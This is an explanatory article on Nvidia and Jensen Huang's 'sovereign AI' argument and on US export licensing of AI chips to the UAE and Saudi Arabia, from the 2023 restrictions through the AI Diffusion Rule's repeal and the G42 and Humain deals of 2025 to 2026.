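# Nvidia and Jensen Huang's "sovereign AI" argument against restricting chip sales to the Gulf

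## Nvidia's sovereign AI pitch and the first limits on Gulf chip sales, 2023 to 2024

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors on which most large artificial intelligence (AI) systems run. From 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged governments to build their own AI on domestic infrastructure, an idea the company calls "sovereign AI". The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were natural customers because they have money and energy and want to rely less on oil. Also in 2023, the US government began to require licences for sales of Nvidia's best chips to parts of the Middle East.

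Nvidia answered Washington with a different argument, that countries that cannot buy American chips will buy from rivals, above all Huawei of China, and the United States will lose those markets. Huang made both arguments until 12 November 2026, when Nvidia announced his resignation as president, chief executive and board member. Both favour selling more chips, but that does not make either wrong. The sovereign AI argument concerns what a buyer gains by owning chips, while the argument about rivals concerns what the United States loses by withholding them, so each needs its own evidence.

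### The chips and the licences

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs for video games, but the chips also suit AI. An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, and training and running the model both consist mostly of multiplying those numbers in bulk.

Training a large language model on a single chip would take far too long. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion word fragments, needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per fragment. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, performs perhaps 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so a single H100 would need about 500 years. A thousand would need six months, and 16,000 would need under two weeks. The chips must also share the model between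 their memories and exchange results constantly, so the wiring between them matters nearly as much as the chips.

Nvidia therefore sells whole systems of processors, networking and the software that ties them together. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress put the company's revenue opportunity per gigawatt of data centre at roughly $18 billion for the H100's generation and $40 billion for the newest one. A government that builds at the scale of a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, is a very large customer.

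An export licence is the US government's permission for a particular sale. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, and states the product, buyer, destination and intended use. BIS consults other departments, then approves the application, refuses it, or approves it with conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips. The rules apply to Nvidia's products even though a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, because the designs and much of the technology behind them are American. BIS can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule, by telling a company directly that certain products now need a licence for certain destinations.

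A licence requirement can work like a ban for months at a time, as Nvidia's experience in China shows. In February 2026, on Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that Washington had approved small amounts of an older chip, the H200, for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. By the quarter she reported in August, Nvidia was shipping H200s under licence, but they made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue.

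### The speech in Dubai

Nvidia was already describing sovereign AI to investors in late 2023. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes Kress calling it a "multi-billion dollar opportunity" over the next few years, and Huang saying that countries cannot afford to export their knowledge and culture "for somebody else to then resell AI back to them". Huang gave the best-known version of the argument on 12 February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, where he spoke on stage with Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI.

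Huang began by arguing that a country's data "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history", in the fullest version of the quotation, which Scaria reported for the Gulf news site Zawya. Because the country owns that data, he said, it should refine it and own the resulting "national intelligence". He added, "You cannot allow that to be done by other people." Al Olama asked what the leader of a developing country should do. According to *NVIDIA CEO*, Caulfield's account of the session for the company, Huang recommended building infrastructure and turning the country's language and cultural data into a large language model, the kind of AI system that produces text. "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard," he said.

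Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, also reported Huang's view that fears about AI were overblown, and that some interests were mystifying the technology so that others would do nothing and depend on them. This was a clever argument for a supplier, because it presented a government's caution as a form of dependence. In the remarks these reporters quote, Huang did not explain why dependence on one company's chips should worry a government less.

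Al Olama replied, "We completely subscribe to that vision," and said that the UAE was "moving aggressively" on language models and computing capacity. The same day, Moro Hub, a subsidiary of Dubai's state utility, announced that it would build a data centre with Nvidia. As Scaria noted, Huang cited Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and Core42 as organisations already working on Arabic. Core42 belongs to G42, the Abu Dhabi AI group whose links with China were then under scrutiny in Washington.

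ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, published a critique that treats sovereign AI as an Nvidia sales channel and objects mainly to the scale required. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost more than $100 million, and the critique cites a reported $500 million per training run for GPT-5. Those figures are for the most capable models in the world. Huang was recommending something more modest when he said "not that costly," and a model that handles Arabic well costs far less than one that competes with OpenAI's.

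Even so, the gap in hardware is wide. *What Is Sovereign AI?*, an early 2024 Nvidia explainer by Lee, gave the example of a French supercomputer with 1,016 H100s. In August 2026 Kress described a single American site, intended for OpenAI, that could hold about 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs with each generation of equipment. Huang's claim therefore seems fair for a national language model but badly misleading for a national rival to the leading labs, and Huang did not distinguish between the two in the speech.

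Nvidia has since reworded its account of the speech. On 23 June 2026 the title on Nvidia's website was still "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". By 22 August Nvidia had changed it to "Every Country Needs AI", and "sovereign AI" in the text had become "AI adapted for each country". Nvidia kept Huang's quotations and the opening line about every country owning the production of its intelligence. The new version doesn't explain the change. Another page on Nvidia's site still used "sovereign AI" on 24 August, and Kress used the phrase with investors two days later.

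### What a buyer of chips comes to own

Nvidia's pitch shifts between several meanings of "sovereign", each a different kind of control. A country can own its data, or it can own the hardware, directly or through a local company. It can control the model, which means holding the weights and deciding how to train them, when to change them and who may use them. Or it can be free of foreign legal control, so that no other government can set terms for the system or cut off its supplies.

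Nvidia has offered all of these at some point. Lee defined sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks", and included models developed by local teams. Nvidia's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, a July 2026 page that reuses much of Lee's text without the word "sovereign", goes further. It describes "locally owned, operated and governed" data centres, and models that run on local infrastructure "subject only to local laws".

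A chip purchase does provide hardware, but the owner is often a private company rather than the state. Kress told investors in August 2026 that Nvidia's sovereign business ran mainly through regional "neoclouds", companies that buy GPUs and rent out time on them. Nvidia had also begun to guarantee some of these companies a minimum income in return for a share of any rental revenue above that amount, an arrangement Kress described as getting "paid twice".

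In Huang's argument, a country already owns its data before it buys any chips. A government can keep legal title to its records while a foreign cloud company processes them under contract. Local chips let it process the records without ever sending them abroad, which matters a good deal for health files or military archives but less for a corpus of published Arabic.

Controlling a model takes more than chips. Training one also requires engineers, text and money for failed attempts, and a government that lacks them may fill a data centre with GPUs and still run someone else's model on it. Meanwhile, a developer with modest hardware can download a model whose maker has published the weights, adapt it, and control that copy completely. Huang's advice to build infrastructure first makes sense for a country that intends to train from scratch, but less so for one that mainly wants a good model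 in its own language.

US export rules continue to apply to controlled chips after delivery, so a system that uses them is not "subject only to local laws", even if the buyer owns it. The owner may need permission to resell the chips or send them elsewhere, and must observe any conditions in the licence. Each new generation of chips can require another application. A government that buys GPUs to avoid relying on an American cloud company therefore ends up relying on the US Commerce Department. Ownership does give some protection against a sudden cut-off, because Washington would find it much harder to retrieve installed chips than to order an American company to close a foreign customer's account.

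### What Nvidia earns from it

Nvidia had a large and growing financial stake in sovereign AI. In the February 2026 call, Kress said that sovereign AI revenue had more than tripled to over $30 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. That was about 15% of Nvidia's $194 billion in data centre revenue. The increase implies sovereign AI revenue of roughly $10 billion in fiscal 2025. Kress had earlier projected a little over $20 billion for fiscal 2026, according to AllMind AI, a financial news service. In August 2026 she said that quarterly sovereign AI sales had risen 35% from the previous quarter and more than tripled from a year earlier, but she gave no dollar amount.

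Kress said that customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom accounted for most of the fiscal 2026 total, so this growth is weak evidence about the Gulf, where Washington was restricting sales. Huang had met the leaders of three of those five countries in the six months before the Dubai speech, and his travels may have helped Nvidia win business there.

Sovereign AI revenue also matters to Nvidia because it comes from buyers who are less likely to become competitors. The five largest cloud companies supplied slightly more than half of Nvidia's data centre revenue in fiscal 2026, and several of them design their own AI chips. Kress described the market beyond them as customers "with no interest in designing their own custom silicon". She also said that a country will give land and power to a local cloud partner "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler",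 meaning a very large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft.

However, Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028. Until then, Nvidia can probably sell any chip that cannot go to Abu Dhabi to another buyer. Its immediate loss from a refused licence is therefore smaller than the headline value of the order, and it has a stronger commercial interest in which countries come to depend on its technology over the long run.

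### Licensing reaches the Gulf

The first restriction was at least six months old when Huang spoke in Dubai. In a regulatory filing dated 28 August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it of "an additional licensing requirement" for some A100 and H100 chips. (The A100 was the H100's predecessor.) The requirement applied to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". AGBI, a Gulf business news site, noted that the company did not name the countries or give a reason. Nvidia said that the rule "doesn't affect a meaningful portion of our revenue", according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia's AI chips hit with new curbs for export*.

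Concern about China most likely explains the 2023 requirement. When Washington restricted the same chips for China in 2022, officials told Nvidia that they wanted to address the risk of use by, or diversion to, the Chinese military. Diversion is the transfer of exported chips to a buyer or country that the rules do not allow, and it is an obvious concern in a Gulf trading hub with close ties to Beijing. Verdict, a business technology site, described the 2023 requirement as an effort to curb China's progress in AI, and connected it with talks between China and the UAE on AI cooperation and with thousands of chip orders. This is a journalist's interpretation, not an official statement, but it fits the reason officials gave in 2022.

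A Chinese company can also train a model on chips without diverting them, by renting time on a data centre in another country over the internet. This is called remote access, and US export law did not generally treat it as an export. Inspectors can find all the GPUs in an Abu Dhabi data centre in place while a customer in Shenzhen uses them. Any safeguard against this has to cover the data centre's customers as well as its hardware.

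Both worries applied to G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. The company had used Huawei equipment, had worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid-19 testing, and had invested in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the US House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 itself. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese military. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already told the *Financial Times* that it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and its investment arm sold its Chinese holdings early in 2024.

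In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. Microsoft took a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud and to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The companies also signed a binding agreement on the secure development and use of AI, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. American officials had taken part in the negotiations.

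The bargain fits awkwardly with Huang's speech two months earlier. G42 gained a route to American technology by accepting an American company on its board and in its data centres, and by using only suppliers acceptable to Washington. It ended up owning more computing power but had less freedom in how to use it. Smith later told Reuters that the partnership might eventually send advanced chips, and even model weights, to the UAE, a transfer that would need US government approval. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to replace such case-by-case bargaining with the AI Diffusion Rule, a single set of worldwide terms.

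## Nvidia's case against the AI Diffusion Rule, and the rule's end

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule took effect at once, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia got the outcome it wanted, but because the caps on chip sales never operated, its warnings about them were never tested.

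### What a Gulf buyer could get

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then relaxed the requirement depending on where the buyer had its headquarters. Companies from 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy without a cap, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). Buyers in China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Lawyers called the allies tier 1, the embargoed countries tier 3 and everyone else tier 2. The law firm Clifford Chance's guide, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), puts the UAE and Saudi Arabia in tier 2, along with Israel, Singapore and Poland.

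For a tier 2 country, BIS would normally approve licences until the chips licensed from 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, and would then refuse. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, although it manages less than half of that in a real training run. The conversion is short:

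- One H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP
- Country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, another law firm's summary, rounds this to 50,000. Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told BIS in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that Nvidia's GB200 runs at 2,500 trillion operations a second. At that speed each chip counts as 40,000 TPP, so fewer than 20,000 would have fit under the cap.

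Even so, 50,000 H100s is a lot of computing power for a national language model. Training a model with 70 billion weights that would take one H100 about 500 years would take 50,000 of them under four days. The cap would hardly have affected the modest project that Huang recommended in Dubai, but it would have mattered to a government that wanted to rent out computing power to a whole region or compete with the leading American labs.

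Buyers also had several ways to purchase chips outside the cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the limits as numbers of chips, while the rule gives them in TPP.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country, 2025–27 | 50,000 |
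| Ordinary licences, if the government gave Washington security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Approved universal operator (tier 1 companies only) | 7% of the company's own AI computing power in any one tier 2 country | Depends on the company |

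Chips belonging to approved operators did not count against the country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. G42 could therefore have applied to become a national operator and, if approved, could have held more than six times the UAE's basic allocation by 2027. This would have required an agreement between the American and Emirati governments. G42 would also have had to meet high American security standards, keep Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment out of its supply chain, and give BIS a list of its customers every six months. It had already accepted some similar conditions in its deal with Microsoft.

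The rule was easier on American cloud companies. One with universal status could build in many countries under a single authorisation, as long as it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in tier 1 countries and at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in the UAE. So a Gulf government that wanted a lot of computing power quickly had a reason to let Microsoft or Amazon own it, which was the opposite of what Huang had advised.

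The rule also added model weights to the US control list, under a new entry, 4E091. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as the 70-billion-weight model needs. Open models were exempt, as were closed models no more capable than the best open one. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for any recipient headquartered outside tier 1, so G42 could not expect to receive such weights. OpenAI or Microsoft could store them in Abu Dhabi without a licence if the data centre met the security standards.

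The control also covered some foreign models. An Emirati company that trained a closed model above the threshold on American-designed chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights abroad or pass them to another company in the UAE. Washington would therefore have had a say over the "national intelligence" that Huang told governments to own.

### Nvidia's statement

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, responded in a statement on the day the rule was announced. Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*, called the statement "unusually blunt" for a company that had often left such arguments to trade associations. Nvidia had spent only $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. Finkle also praised the first Trump administration at some length, a week before Trump's second term began.

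The argument against the rule comes down to four premises:

1. The rule controls mainstream technology, including some that is already in gaming PCs.
2. The Biden administration drafted it in secret and without proper legislative review.
3. It controls the world market without making the United States more secure.
4. Foreign buyers will turn to other suppliers, so American companies will lose their lead.

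Finkle stated the last of these only in part. He wrote that the rule would weaken "America's global competitiveness" and squander the country's technological advantage, but named no rival and did not say where the customers would go. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had addressed both points six days earlier. Its *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) argued that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and that Chinese firms "will happily supply the computing power".

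These arguments differ from the one Huang made in Dubai, where he told a foreign government that it must not let other people produce its intelligence. Finkle told Washington that AI abroad is "built on American technology" and promotes American interests. Both can be true, since a country may gain control of its data while the United States gains influence over its supply of chips. But they are in tension, because the buyer becomes less independent as American chips give Washington more influence.

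Finkle's stated goal was also close to that of the officials he was attacking, since both wanted American technology to spread. The White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The two sides disagreed about how much of the technology should go where, and on what conditions.

### Testing the premises

The point about gaming PCs was weak. Under the rule, exporters could generally ship chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside tier 3 without applying for a licence, so a shop in Dubai could go on selling graphics cards. Finkle had a stronger point if "mainstream" meant the data centre chips that ordinary companies and universities use, but the exemption for small orders covered many of those buyers. The White House said that the "overwhelming majority" of orders fell below the limit, but Nvidia earns most of its money from very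 large orders.

The charge of secrecy was partly fair. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. It had received 67 comments by mid-May (BIS, 2025). But the White House described ten months of discussions with industry, foreign allies and members of both parties in Congress, and ITIF had been able to criticise the planned caps before BIS published them. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress had also given the executive branch the power to write such rules.

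Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) that the rule would help keep the most advanced AI technology from "our foreign adversaries" while the United States shared its benefits with partners. The rule's preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces in part, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the security dangers that officials had in mind. A worldwide licence requirement makes smuggling harder because a smuggler can set up a shell company in any country where the requirement does not apply.

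National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in the same announcement that the rule also aimed to keep the training of the most capable models in the United States and allied countries. This aim had less to do with China. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule as partly a response to growing Saudi and Emirati interest in AI exports. In April 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) recommended keeping "cap-like restrictions" on countries that could leapfrog the United States, and gave the UAE and Saudi Arabia as examples. It also wanted small quantities of chips to be easy to export.

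Finkle had complained that the rule was "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure", and he had a point, because the caps were meant to limit some friendly countries too. But the rule could still have helped security. If the most capable models are as dangerous as the preamble suggests, it matters where developers train them and who controls the data centres, even when China is not involved.

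Caps were a blunt way to pursue either aim. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) supported steering the distribution of American chips but warned that overly broad or complex rules could stifle legitimate trade. It recommended technology that verifies a chip's location, which would address smuggling directly.

The remaining prediction, that buyers would go elsewhere, depends on whether Huawei had enough good chips to export and on what would have happened to the chips Nvidia could not send to the Gulf. Anthropic argued that chips and power equipment were too scarce for companies to build at full scale both in the United States and overseas, so caps would move construction to America. If so, Nvidia would have lost few sales at first, though it might still have lost customers it wanted for the long run.

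*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), offers a subtler version of the worry that seems harder to dismiss. It predicted that tier 2 countries would gradually move away from American control. The rule exempted published weights, which gave those countries a reason to favour open models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were already offering them. A Gulf government could keep buying from Nvidia and still come to depend on Chinese AI, which would weaken American influence even if Nvidia lost no sales.

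### Anthropic, the lobsters and the baby bumps

Anthropic filed its submission on 29 April 2025 and published a summary the next day. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), it supported the rule and asked for three changes: more chips for tier 2 countries that signed security agreements, a lower limit for orders without a licence, and more money for enforcement. It valued the 1,700 H100s that a buyer could order without a licence at about $40 million, and warned that smugglers could repeatedly buy just under the limit. But the rule added up each buyer's purchases over a calendar year, counting by parent company, so smugglers would have needed multiple shell companies, which Anthropic believed Chinese firms had.

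Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs "alongside live lobsters". An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these stories as "tall tales" and said American firms should focus on innovation, Fortune reported. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition, according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My! Read NVIDIA's Criticism of Anthropic*.

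Both incidents happened. TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies* describes a woman who entered China with 202 Intel processors under a fake pregnant belly, and two people whom Hong Kong customs officers caught with 70 graphics cards and 617 pounds of lobsters. But the Intel processors were not AI chips, and a data centre uses far more than 70 graphics cards. Anthropic also cited 53,000 chips worth $12 million that went to China through South Korea. Those chips averaged about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100.

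The submission cited better evidence, which Nvidia's joke about lobsters did not address: a Singapore prosecution over servers worth $390 million, which Anthropic said had carried Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, and a news report of smuggling networks that regularly handled deals of more than $100 million.

Nvidia stood to gain from selling more chips abroad, and Anthropic, which needs large numbers of them, would face less competition for supply if fewer were exported. The companies also focused on different time periods. Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI by about 2027 and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, so it gave most weight to the next two or three years. Finkle's argument concerned American leadership over the decades in which countries settle on a supplier. Someone who accepts Anthropic's forecast can support the caps while granting that they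 would have reduced Nvidia's market share.

### How the rule ended

In a press release dated 12 May 2025 (the web version followed on 13 May), the Commerce Department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", told its staff not to enforce the rule, and promised a replacement. Earlier licence requirements for sales to the Gulf still applied.

The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, which caused some confusion. BIS had used it to move a 2023 requirement into a different part of the regulations, and companies asked whether that requirement had lapsed too. At the end of May 2026, more than a year later, BIS said in guidance that companies still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any business with a Chinese parent, wherever the business was (Holland & Knight, 2026; Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). An exporter could not, for instance, treat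 a Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary as an ordinary Emirati customer.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote to reject it. The Commerce Department replied that the press release had only announced the start of a longer process.

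GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, found that the planned repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule was not yet final, so there was nothing for Congress to review. The refusal to enforce it did count as a rule, because it was final, applied to everyone and changed policy, and the department should have submitted it to Congress. Finkle had objected to the AI Diffusion Rule on similar grounds, that it was made without proper legislative review. The decision did not force BIS to start enforcing the caps, and Pillsbury, a law firm, said companies were left to make their own judgements about risk.

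BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, but kept an exemption for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over advanced chips made abroad. BIS's press release did not mention the repeal (BIS, 2026).

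### Closed models in foreign data centres

Finkle objected to controls on semiconductors, computers, systems and "even software", but he did not mention model weights. His argument does not easily apply to them, because someone who steals a model's weights can make any number of copies and the developer cannot get them back, while a diverted chip is a single device that becomes outdated.

The AI Diffusion Rule allowed foreign customers to use a closed model by sending requests over the internet to a data centre in the United States. A government that wants to keep sensitive records at home needs the model to run in its own country. Nvidia's sovereign AI pitch therefore adds to the demand for placing closed weights abroad. The American developer would still control the model, so hosting the weights would not make them the government's own.

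To guard against theft, the rule let an approved operator store controlled model weights in a tier 2 country only if a tier 1 company owned or operated the facility. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

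American developers no longer need a licence under 4E091 to put their model weights in Abu Dhabi, and the entry's storage rules have also ended. The US government can still attach security conditions to chip licences, and companies can agree to conditions of their own, as Microsoft and G42 did in 2024. In its case for selling the hardware, Nvidia does not say what those conditions should be.

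## The UAE and Saudi chip deals, from May 2025 to November 2026

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, as the president was starting a tour of the Gulf. It then bargained separately with the UAE and Saudi Arabia instead of imposing worldwide caps. Since July 2026, the UAE's government and a list of approved companies have been able to import Nvidia's best chips without a licence, while Saudi buyers still need one.

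### Plans, licences and deliveries

During the tour, the UAE unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It will be the largest facility of its kind outside the United States once complete, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). The campus will centre on Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is developing with several American companies. Nvidia is to supply its GB300 chips, the successors to the GB200. The United States and the UAE also reached a preliminary agreement on UAE imports of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia announced a partnership with Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund.

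The licences came six months later and covered far fewer chips. On 19 November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Later that day the Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 GB300s "to both G42 and Humain", in Hancock's words. This could mean 35,000 for each company or 35,000 between them, so Humain was cleared for at most about 6% of the chips it planned to buy.

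Companies announced the size of some of these projects in chips and others in units of power, so the table converts between the two at about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. That ratio comes from a plan Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026 for around 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts. The conversion is rough because different generations of chip draw different amounts of power.

| Date | Country | Announcement | Approximate chips | Stage |
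|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE | 5-gigawatt campus | 1.6 million | Plan |
| May 2025 | UAE | Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt of that campus | 320,000 | Plan |
| November 2025 | Saudi Arabia | Humain's intended purchases | 600,000 | Plan |
| November 2025 | Saudi Arabia | 500-megawatt data centre for Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI | 160,000 | Plan |
| November 2025 | Both | GB300s for G42 and Humain | 35,000, for each or in total | Licensed |
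| October 2026 | Saudi Arabia | Humain's 84-megawatt programme | 27,000 | Plan, starting in late 2026 |

At the GB200's rating of 40,000 TPP per chip, the 35,000 licensed chips come to 1.4 billion TPP, still well above the abandoned Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country. But an approved national operator could have held far more by 2027, so G42 might have been allowed more chips under the rule than under its first licence after the rule ended.

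Some chips have arrived in the UAE. In July 2026 Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, cited an earlier Gulf News report in which Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced the first batch under the partnership. That is evidence of a delivery, but not of how many chips are running. In mid-November Hancock still wrote that Nvidia "will supply" the chips for Stargate UAE, and the first phase of Humain's latest programme was due to begin only in the last quarter of the year. Neither country's announced gigawatts should therefore be counted as working capacity.

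### The UAE's new status

US export rules sort countries into groups. The UAE had been in groups D:3 and D:4, which face restrictions because of concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved it to group A:5, which includes NATO countries and other close allies and receives the most favourable treatment.

The move alone would have opened the UAE to chip sales generally, because BIS had been enforcing the licence requirement for advanced chips only for countries in certain D groups and for companies headquartered in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries such as China. BIS prevented this by keeping the requirement for the UAE, with exemptions for particular buyers. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, also corrects press reports of licence-free trade, explaining that the rule widens access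 to exceptions but leaves the underlying licence requirements in place.

The official notice, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exempts these buyers of advanced chips:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and Core42, the only Emirati companies on the list.
- Certain American companies and their subsidiaries. Freifeld names Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

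Both the final recipient and every end user of a shipment must be on the list. Nvidia can therefore send GB300s to G42 without applying to BIS, but needs a licence to send them to an unlisted Emirati bank. G42 also needs a licence to pass its own chips on. BIS did not put MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, on the list, but said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX.

BIS expected the whole change, which also covers military equipment and satellites, to spare exporters about 50 applications a year and save them $950 in paperwork costs. The larger gain is that approved buyers no longer face delays, refusals or conditions on ordinary orders.

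The Iran war helped the UAE's case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It also cites an Emirati commitment to match investment in the UAE with investment in American AI infrastructure. Neither reason has much to do with whether chips are safe in Abu Dhabi, but BIS did address that question in the Federal Register notice, where it praised the UAE's own trade controls and noted that it keeps an export control officer in the country.

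Freifeld points out that the UAE is the only member of group A:5 that does not belong to any multilateral export control regime, in which governments coordinate their restrictions on sensitive goods. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in A:5. This suggests that the upgrade was a reward for a particular political and military relationship, and that another Gulf state could not get the same treatment just by tightening its customs checks.

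The war also showed that the Gulf is a risky place to concentrate computing power. Abu Dhabi is within range of Iranian missiles and drones, and nobody can move a gigawatt data centre at short notice. A Gulf government that keeps its AI at home to guard against a foreign cut-off takes on this physical risk.

### Who controls the computing power

Under the exemption, G42 and Core42 must apply to BIS to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, adds that the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS did not explain in the notice what becoming a US company would involve. It could range from registering a parent company in Delaware, which would change little, to selling a controlling stake to Americans,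 which would change a great deal.

This is hard to reconcile with Huang's advice in Dubai that a country must not let other people produce its intelligence. The UAE's leading AI company can get the easiest access to Nvidia's chips by ceasing to be an Emirati company, at least legally. It may instead ask to stay on the list as it is, and BIS may well agree, but its access would then depend on a new American decision less than nine months after Washington announced the exemption.

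American companies also play a large part in running the data centres. Under the May 2025 plan for Stargate UAE, G42 builds the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. In Saudi Arabia, 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October 2026 programme are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are spread evenly across that capacity, about 16,000 of the 27,000 would serve that customer, leaving about 11,000 for everyone else.

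Leasing computing capacity to American AI companies makes business sense for Humain. The companies need energy and capital, which the Gulf has, and Humain can own the equipment and collect rent. It also gains some bargaining power, since a tenant that depends on 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia has a reason to lobby Washington on the kingdom's behalf. But Humain does not control what its tenants' models do, so most of the capacity in its programme adds more to Saudi income than to Saudi control over AI.

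Some potential tenants, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, develop closed models and can now import chips into the UAE without a licence. The control on model weights is also gone, so they are free to run their best models in Abu Dhabi, but this does not show that any of them has put closed weights there.

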